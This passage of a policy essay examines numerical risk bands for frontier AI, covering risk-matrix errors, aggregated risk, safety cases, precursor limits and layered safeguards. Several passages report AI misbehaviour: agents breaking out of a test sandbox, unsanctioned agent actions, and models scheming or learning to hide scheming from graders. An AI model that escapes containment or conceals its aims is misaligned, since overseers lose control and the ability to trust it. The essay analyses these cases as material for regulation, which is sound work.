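The two poker hands may have been swapped. These mistakes are easy to correct, but until then the examples could mislead the people they are meant to help. An assessor who judges a scenario to be about as likely as three double sixes in a row, and therefore chooses LL-6, overstates its probability by a factor of at least 47.

Another problem is that the risk level depends on the length of the period assessed. Wisakanto and colleagues give one year and five years as examples, and a small probability is almost five times as large over the longer period. If estimates are spread evenly across each band on a logarithmic scale, about 70% of them will move up a band. A scenario in HSL-3 with a probability of 0.3% per year has a risk level of 5 over one year and 6 over five. The assessor has to record the period, so a reader can convert the figures,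 but the risk level alone doesn't show which period she used. A standard that adopted the scheme would have to specify a single period.

### Larger risks with lower ratings

The risk level can also put two scenarios in the wrong order. In these comparisons, expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, and each band includes its lower limit.

| Scenario | Levels | Risk level | Expected deaths |
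|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 690 deaths | LL-8, HSL-2 | 5 | 621 |
| 1% chance of 700 deaths | LL-7, HSL-3 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 110,000 chance of 490 million deaths | LL-3, HSL-5 | 5 | 4,455 |
| 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths | LL-1, HSL-6 | 6 | 5 |

A 90% chance of 690 deaths gets a lower rating than a 1% chance of 700 deaths, although it has about 89 times as many expected deaths. In the bottom pair, the difference is nearly 900-fold. A regulator's possible preference for stricter limits on larger accidents can't justify either result, because 690 deaths are practically as bad as 700, and 490 million as bad as 500 million. The ratings are in the wrong order because the assessor rounds the probability and the severity to a band before combining them, so a tiny difference in severity can move a scenario into a different band.

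Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, described this fault in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a table of likelihood against severity can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Wisakanto and colleagues' level 4 includes both a 1% chance of one death and a nearly 1-in-10,000 chance of nearly 3.5 million deaths. The expected deaths are 0.01 and nearly 350, a difference of about 35,000 times. Cox also warned that such tables can do worse than random choice when the most severe events are the least likely, as catastrophes usually are.

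The scheme does pass one of Cox's minimum tests, that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The smallest risk at level 9 is a 10% chance of 3.5 million deaths, or 350,000 expected deaths, while no risk at level 0 has more than about 0.01 expected deaths. The table therefore separates very large risks from trivial ones, and its errors are in the middle, where a regulator would probably draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. An assessor who has already estimated a probability and a number of deaths can avoid the problem by multiplying them and reporting the result next to the risk level.

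### The case for coarse bands

Wisakanto and colleagues defend wide bands as more honest than exact figures. An assessor may have good reasons to place the probability of an event that has never happened between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, but nobody can defend a figure of 0.00037. With wide bands, the assessor also doesn't have to work out a separate uncertainty for every estimate. They argue that the decision about a global catastrophe depends mostly on the size of the harm and on whether its probability is more than trivial. An event that would kill 8 billion people has 800,000 expected deaths at a probability of one in 10,000 and 8,000 at one in a million, and most people would want to prevent it in either case.

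Rough numbers also let others find the mistakes behind them. The online essay *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* illustrates this with the Reactor Safety Study. This is a good argument for the framework's requirement that assessors record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. It is a weaker argument for the final risk level, since a reader who sees only a risk level of 4 can't tell which of seven cells it came from.

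The width of a band also understates how uncertain many estimates are. A band spans a factor of 10, but the 90% interval in the earlier example of an attack with four uncertain factors spans a factor of about 1,400. An assessor who writes "LL-5" for such a scenario looks more certain than she is, and "LL-3 to LL-7" would be better. Wisakanto and colleagues list error bars as future research. Their framework does not yet set a required level of confidence, which is one of the five parts of a complete band. Choosing the highest justified estimate is cautious, but it doesn't tell a reader how likely the true probability is to be higher.

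They acknowledge the role of judgment. In their comparison of assessment methods, they give probabilistic risk assessment a low mark for enforcing objectivity, and they accept that two teams may reach different results. Nobody will know how often independent teams choose the same band until several of them assess the same AI system.

### Ten acceptable risks

Reporting only the highest risk level hides the combined effect of many risks. Suppose a regulator accepts any system up to level 4, and an assessor finds one serious scenario in each of the framework's ten groups of aspects. Each scenario has a probability of 0.0009 and would kill 4,000 people, which puts it in LL-5 and HSL-3 and gives it a risk level of 4. The report card therefore shows a maximum of 4, and the system passes.

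If the ten scenarios are independent, the probability that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰ ≈ 0.009.

This probability is in LL-6, which gives an HSL-3 event a risk level of 5. The system is over the limit, although each risk on its own is within the limit.

The risk level is also 5 if the scenarios are dependent. If one shared cause would set off all ten at once, the probability stays at 0.0009, but the number of deaths rises to 40,000, which puts the severity at HSL-4.

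The bands are a factor of ten wide, so ten independent risks in one band will almost always add up to a probability in the next band up. Two risks are enough if both are near the top of their band. A regulator can prevent this by dividing a total limit among the scenarios, as aviation regulators did with failure conditions.

Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum because an average would let many small risks dilute a large one, and a simple sum could count the same risk twice. Their groups overlap on purpose, so one cyberattack might appear under the model's autonomy, its knowledge of software and its effect on infrastructure. An assessor could avoid double counting by merging duplicates before adding the probabilities. The sum would then be an upper limit on the probability that at least one scenario happens, whether or not the scenarios are independent. A second output of the spreadsheet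 makes this easier by counting the scenarios in each cell of the risk table.

A recent survey shows how much the total can depend on overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, assuming that companies and governments carry on as they do now. For 18 of them, they put the probability of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, at 10% or higher. If all 18 are at exactly 10% and independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

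1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

If the same catastrophe accounts for all 18 answers, the probability is only 10%. Wisakanto and colleagues' top likelihood level runs from 10% to 100%, so a catastrophe that killed a million people would have a risk level of 8 in both cases.

The 10% figures warrant some caution. MIT FutureTech, a research group that published a chart of expert answers on 24 AI risks, explains that the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and that the chart shows averages. An expert who had no idea of the answer and spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%. A few such experts could raise the average considerably, even if most others thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

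### Four other proposals

Other groups have focused more on who should set the limits of each band than on where those limits should be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would have each developer commit to a "risk tolerance", a level of risk it will not exceed. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of discussions about common risk tiers among experts from government, industry and universities, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on deciding which risks nobody should accept. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, called for governments to approve numerical limits before powerful models are released.

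| Proposal | Who sets the limits | Evidence that places a system | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | They set the band edges, and users decide what is acceptable | Scenario estimates by an assessor or a team | A report card for whoever decides |
| Campos and colleagues | Regulators, or developers until regulators act | Test scores and safeguard performance, linked to harm by a risk model | Development stops if safeguards fall short |
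| Caputo and colleagues | Society, by a process still to be chosen | Numerical estimates where possible, otherwise scenarios or capabilities | Safeguards for each tier, and no deployment if the risk stays too high |
| Raman and colleagues | Developers and governments, after wide consultation | Capability tests, comparisons with a base case, and estimates of likelihood and impact | Preventive limits with a margin of safety |
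| Future of Life Institute | National authorities | The developer's own assessment | No deployment without approval |

Campos and colleagues would prefer to express the tolerance as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time. This measure avoids the reversals in the risk table, because 621 expected deaths always count for more than 7. It also treats 100 certain deaths the same as a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million deaths, so a regulator who wants to be stricter about large catastrophes would need another rule.

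Where severity is hard to measure, they suggest limiting the probability of a described scenario. Their example is a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This would be very loose as an actual limit, because a constant 10% per year amounts to a 41% chance over five years, and "damage" could mean anything from a broken pump to a national blackout.

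The more useful part of their proposal is the way it connects the tolerance to things a developer can measure. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1% chance per year of a particular attack. A risk model predicts that the chance will be 20% once AI systems reach a certain score on a hacking test, if nothing prevents misuse. The safeguards then have to remove 95% of the risk:

0.20 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.01.

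If the developer can show only a 90% reduction, the remaining risk is 2%, and the developer has to stop development until the safeguards improve. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, test score and safeguard performance) determine the third. Campos and colleagues point out that there are few safeguards against the worst risks, so developers may in practice have to limit the model's capabilities. The 20% figure is the weak point, because it would come mostly from expert judgment. If the true figure were 60%, safeguards that removed 95% of the risk would leave a 3% risk, three times the tolerance.

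Caputo and colleagues base their tiers on expected harm and suggest names such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". In their illustration, society might accept a fairly insignificant harm with a probability of 85% and a serious harm with a probability of 1%, but reject the same harms at 95% and 5%. If expected harm alone decides the tier, the serious harm must be more than 17 but less than 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. It must be more than 17 times as bad because a 5% chance of it is rejected while an 85% chance of the insignificant harm is accepted, and less than 95 times as bad because a 1% chance of it is accepted while a 95% chance of the insignificant harm is rejected.

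A catastrophe that kills thousands of people is far more than 95 times as bad as an insignificant harm, so a 1% chance of one would have to be in a much worse tier. The percentages were only meant to show the form of a table, but a committee could easily make the same kind of mistake in a real standard if it picked cutoffs one at a time because each sounded reasonable.

Caputo and colleagues think that numerical tiers suit cybersecurity best. Organisations already report many incidents, and AI will probably cause small losses in weakly defended systems before it causes large ones in well-defended systems. Analysts will therefore have a chance to correct their estimates. For risks that are hard to quantify, the top tier would describe a complete disaster, and lower tiers would describe partial versions of it. They also note that society bears the combined risk from all companies, so assessing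 one company's process can't show whether the total risk is acceptable.

Raman and colleagues include large-scale discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption among the risks that could become intolerable. These harms can build up from millions of small decisions, with no single incident to count. A limit on, say, the difference in loan approvals between two groups would fit them better than a probability band.

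Raman and colleagues neither recommend definitive likelihoods nor explicitly draw red lines, because estimates for new kinds of catastrophe tend to give a broad range instead of a clear line. They advise leaving a margin of safety for this uncertainty, and prefer thresholds that are "good, not perfect" to none. The margin would have to be large. In the four-factor example, the estimate was uncertain by a factor of 37 in each direction. To be 95% sure that a risk like that is below 1% per year, an assessor would need a best estimate below

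0.01 / 37 ≈ 0.00027,

or about one in 3,700 per year.

The Future of Life Institute's proposal builds on the safety levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023. At the third level, which covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, the developer would submit an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm "below authorized levels". National authorities would have to approve the assessment in every country where people can use the model. The Institute doesn't propose a figure for these levels, so each country could choose its own. If one country authorised a risk of one in 1,000 per year and another one in 100,000, a company that offers its model over the internet could block users in the stricter country. If the company instead let anyone download the model, it would have to meet the stricter limit everywhere, because it couldn't block users by country.

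The Institute asks for mathematical proof instead of a probability for models that could lead to AI as capable as human experts at all economically valuable mental work. An international body would certify that the model provably meets its specifications, including human control, a shutdown switch that nobody can remove, and alignment with human values. Such a proof would come closest to justifying Wisakanto and colleagues' LL-0, but it would apply only to precisely defined properties, and human values have no agreed mathematical definition.

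## What a standard can require when the band cannot be verified

A regulator can set a limit of one AI catastrophe per 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ per year) even though no developer can verify that its model complies. Every developer that wants to sell a model would then submit a calculation with a result below the limit, and such calculations are easy to produce.

In the earlier example of an attack with four uncertain factors, the best guesses multiplied to 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, 30 times this limit. If the developer's analyst divides each factor by 2.4, the product falls by a factor of 2.4⁴ ≈ 33, to 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the model passes. All four lowered values are still inside the assessor's 90% ranges, so a reviewer would struggle to call any of them wrong.

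Even an honest analyst can produce a biased estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn that people who build a model with a desired outcome in mind tend to reach that outcome. The danger is greatest when several models exist and all are known to be incomplete, as in AI.

Requiring a number also encourages omissions, because a scenario that nobody has analysed adds nothing to the total. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer found this fault in the safety frameworks that five AI companies published between 2023 and early 2025. They wrote for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, but they speak only for themselves. They object that the companies assume any risk outside their frameworks is low enough to leave out. Anthropic's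 policy of March 2025, for example, made no commitments about highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand that capability well enough. Leaving a risk out has the same effect as setting it to zero, even though poor understanding is a reason for a wide estimate.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even an honest and thorough calculation may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write the probability of the catastrophe as

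P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability if its own argument is sound. Suppose that a report puts this at one in a billion. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, a one-in-100 chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The probability is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the developer's calculated figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the calculated figure to one in a trillion would barely reduce it. The table gives the results for other assumptions, all starting from one in a billion.

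| Chance that the argument is flawed | If flawed, 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe | If flawed, 1 in 100 | If flawed, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, included an argument of about 30 steps that it would not create a form of matter able to consume the Earth. The resulting estimate of the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance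 of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

That argument was flawed because it relied on natural collisions between cosmic rays not having destroyed the Moon or the stars, but people can only exist to observe this in places that have survived. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument in 2005. Their new limit was even lower, at 10⁻¹² per year, so the mistake was harmless.

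A mistake in a safety argument is less likely to be harmless in AI than in physics, because attackers look for gaps in a company's safeguards, and a misaligned model might too. Collman and colleagues point out that against such an opponent, covering 99% of the weak points can mean stopping only 1% of attacks. The right-hand column of the table is therefore hard to justify for AI.

Extra uncertainty can lower an estimate near 50% as easily as raise it, but an estimate below one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues answer the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can disprove that dropping a pencil will end the world. They argue that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. This argument does not apply to AI, because AI companies have described plausible mechanisms for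 catastrophe in their own policies.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If one argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and an independent one has a one-in-100 chance, the chance that both are flawed is 10⁻⁵. If the chance of catastrophe when the arguments are flawed is one in 100, adding the second argument reduces the risk from flaws from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷. Physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. They added that stable black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and that natural ones would then have done visible damage already. Even if both points were wrong, the long lives of dense stars showed that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly.

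But some probabilities are too low for even several arguments to support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of these physicists spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. If a flaw in the arguments would mean a one-in-100 chance of disaster, the chance of such a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁸ for that figure to hold.

### Capping the claim

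A regulator can limit how much reliability anyone may claim, even when a calculation supports a stronger claim. For safety-critical software, the British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited allowed no claim below 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, a rate that testing can feasibly demonstrate.

The Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk, which started up in 1995, shows what engineers do under such a cap. Computers run its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The designers first aimed for 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, but the safety argument later needed only about 10⁻³, because a secondary system without software can also shut the reactor down after the more frequent faults. Suppose such a plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year and may fail to shut down at most once in 10 million years. If engineers can claim no better than 10⁻³ for the software, the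 secondary system can fail in at most one in 10,000 of the cases where the software fails.

The cap makes engineers add a different kind of protection instead of refining the argument for the one they have. In AI, that second protection is hard to find. If a regulator barred companies from claiming that their filters stop more than 99% of determined attackers, the rest of the protection against biological attacks could come from outside the model, for instance from companies that screen orders for dangerous DNA. But for loss of control, nobody has a simple, separate system, like Sizewell's secondary one, that is known to work against a highly capable model. The number in the cap is also a judgment, though a cautious judgment does less damage than an optimistic calculation.

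### Assuming that a safeguard fails

Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe does not require anyone to estimate how likely a failure is, because an inspector assumes that a part has failed and works out what would happen to the airplane.

AI companies have begun to describe their safeguards in similar terms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection that reduce the company's dependence on any single safeguard. OpenAI learned from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which its own agents broke out of a test, not to rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from other computers) alone. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, thinks the industry still has much less redundancy than a nuclear plant, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

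"Reducing dependence" is weaker than a ban. A standard could require the developer to switch off each layer in turn and show that the others still stop a model that is trying to escape. Independent testers could repeat the test, and nobody would have to estimate how often a layer fails.

The rule depends on what counts as one failure. If a thief copies a model's weights, the company loses its filters, monitoring and sandbox at once. A regulator who treated the theft as a single failure would have to forbid developing any model that could cause a catastrophe in a thief's hands, and would also have to forbid publishing such a model's weights. A regulator who left theft out would miss one of the most likely ways for all the safeguards to fail together. The rule also doesn't cover combinations of separate failures, for which aviation standards still rely on probabilities.

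### Limits on precursors

A standard can limit the rate of events that are common enough to count. AISI's cyber exercise showed that outsiders can measure how often agents take unsanctioned action. A regulator could, for example, allow at most one such action per 10,000 runs. By the rule of three, a developer could support a claim to meet that limit with 30,000 independent runs and no unsanctioned actions, which is expensive but possible.

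Precursors can also reveal a bad estimate of catastrophic risk. Ord and colleagues recommend that a risk model predict smaller, more common accidents as well, so that others can compare those predictions with the accident record. If a developer's model implies one serious sandbox escape every 50 years and three happen in one summer, the developer's estimate for catastrophes needs revising too.

OpenAI has proposed something close to a precursor limit for its own training runs. It recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds that block further training, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

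A developer can meet any such limit by lowering the precursor rate without lowering the risk. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a training method cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own ends, from over 10% to under 1%. The risk of catastrophe fell too if the training removed the tendency, but it may have stayed the same or grown if the model learned to hide the tendency better. To guard against one version of this problem, OpenAI advises developers in its guidelines not to let the automated graders used in training see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model penalized for what it writes there could learn to leave it out.

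### Treating unproven systems as dangerous

Under a default band, a standard places a system without evidence in the worst band until its developer shows that it belongs in a better one.

An assessor can apply the default to one factor at a time. In the four-factor example, the best guess was that a model's help would turn a failed attack into a successful one with a probability of 0.003. If the developer has no evidence for this, the assessor sets the factor to 1, and the estimate becomes

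10 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 attacks per year.

If a trial with volunteers showed that the factor is at most 0.03, the estimate would fall to 0.003 per year. The developer can see which experiment would help most and has a strong reason to pay for it.

OpenAI proposed a default of this kind for the whole industry on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common rules. This is a fair point, since a default that binds only the careful companies gives the others an advantage.

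A default still needs a capability threshold to decide which models it covers. Without one, it would cover even a spam filter, since there is no proof that a spam filter won't cause a catastrophe. Developers also need a way to lift the default with experimental evidence. If no experiment could ever satisfy the assessor, the default is effectively a ban, and a regulator who wants a ban should say so openly.

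### Proving a bound

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose replacing statistical evidence with proof. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The proof can establish a probability bound, for instance that an AI controller will let the pressure in a chemical reactor exceed its limit less than once in a million years.

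A proof covers every input that the world model allows, including ones no tester would think of, so it could rule out a secret phrase that makes an AI system misbehave. Other people can also check the proof, often with much less work than it took to find.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, doubt that formal methods can cope with the complexity of general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are even for simpler software. Developers could avoid part of this difficulty by verifying each plan the AI proposes before anyone carries it out, instead of the network itself. They would still need a formal specification, and a requirement such as "does not help anyone build a weapon" has no mathematical definition.

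The deeper objection is that the world model may be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, designers at Los Alamos predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. A flawless proof based on their model would have given the wrong answer. In Ord and colleagues' formula, a proof can make P(X | A) zero, but the chance that the world model is wrong remains. Physicists at least had a good theory of nuclear reactions, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how a society responds to a new AI model. For now, proofs therefore suit reactors and robots much better than chatbots.

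### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why its system is safe enough for a particular use, and backs each step with evidence. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies and governments could both use safety cases to decide whether a model is safe enough. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the model can be trusted not to cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for the model's safety.

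Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety assurance, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is scrapped. Most of the AI work concentrates on the decision to deploy, so a model counts as safe because its developer looked for problems and didn't find any. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and for which a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. They warn that a safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made.

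They also found a published template in which test evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why those tests would have revealed the danger. For frontier AI, that argument is usually the weakest step.

Their own suggestions leave a gap too. They note that any chance of extinction seems to make severity infinite, and propose to solve this with the British duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. But that duty works only if severity is finite, because no safeguard would be disproportionately expensive against an infinite harm. With 8 billion deaths and £2 million for each death prevented, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction prevents 8 expected deaths and is worth £16 million, so developers would have to pay for a great many safeguards. The goal in their example safety case is that the system "does not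 lead to catastrophic impact", with no probability attached.

OpenAI moved part of the way towards their position in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), so the requirement would apply during development rather than at release. The initial guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment. They include live monitoring that can pause a run automatically and records that nobody can alter afterwards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, the company reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the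 next stage.

A standard could add a requirement to state how confident the developer is in the argument itself. Ord and colleagues suggest splitting this into confidence in the background theory, in the model built on it, and in the calculations. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that its models behave in use as they do in tests. If they do, it is 90% sure that its list of scenarios is adequate, and it is 99% sure of its arithmetic and code. The whole argument is then sound with a probability of

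0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.85.

If there is a 15% chance of a flaw, and the flaw would mean a one-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe, it adds 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the total risk, so the developer cannot claim a band below that. These percentages are also opinions, but a reviewer can see that the list of scenarios is the largest source of doubt and ask for more work on it.

Some critics expect safety cases to fail in practice. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a scheme in which outside auditors can halt development if they find a company's case unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to make judgments without a principled basis, under heavy commercial pressure, and companies could end up continuing as before with the auditors' approval.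 Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that assurance normally assumes known operating conditions and concentrates on intended use. A general-purpose model has neither limit, since people use it for almost anything and some mean harm.

AISI is unsure how much formal structure would help, because the crucial details of any AI safety case will depend on scientific debate about experiments. That debate is easier to follow when the company has written down its argument, so Westover's objection is a stronger argument against using the case as a licence than against requiring a case at all. A regulator could require the case, publish the auditors' doubts, and still apply the precursor limits and the rule against single failures even if the case looks convincing.

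### Whether to wait for better numbers

Collman and colleagues ask companies to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has foreseen, "even if that number is itself a guess", and to halt when the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits. They don't ask companies to verify their numbers before continuing. They argue that companies that publish no such estimate imply a confidence they could not defend. They also expect that honest figures would make continued development look reckless, which would explain why companies avoid giving them.

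Requiring verified figures would be a much stronger demand, and there is a good case against it. No aviation authority has ever verified that a program for controlling an airliner fails less than once in a billion hours, and the American nuclear regulator decided not to license reactors on calculated probabilities. If aviation authorities had waited for verified numbers, passengers would have gone without flight computers that have helped to prevent crashes. Waiting today would similarly deprive people of medical AI that could help them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that risk management cannot avoid rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice with consequences. This argument counts equally against a regulator who refuses to decide until there is data and a company that dismisses a warning because it rests on expert opinion.

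The comparison with aviation holds as long as a failure is limited. A hidden fault in an airliner's software may kill a few hundred people before investigators find it and ground the fleet, but later passengers are safer. Collman and colleagues argue for treating AI differently mainly because nobody knows the upper limit of the harm. If a model caused global harm, its developers might have no chance to correct their estimate. The argument for proceeding on unverified numbers is therefore strong for a system that reads medical scans and weak for one that might escape human control.

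Companies can also wait without abandoning their products. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, while people kept using its earlier models. During such a pause, people lose the benefit that the new model would have added, which is usually much less than the benefit of AI as a whole.

Governments have so far moved more towards shared practices than towards binding limits. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards, and AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements. Companies could publish their risk estimates under such a voluntary scheme before any regulator has to rely on them.
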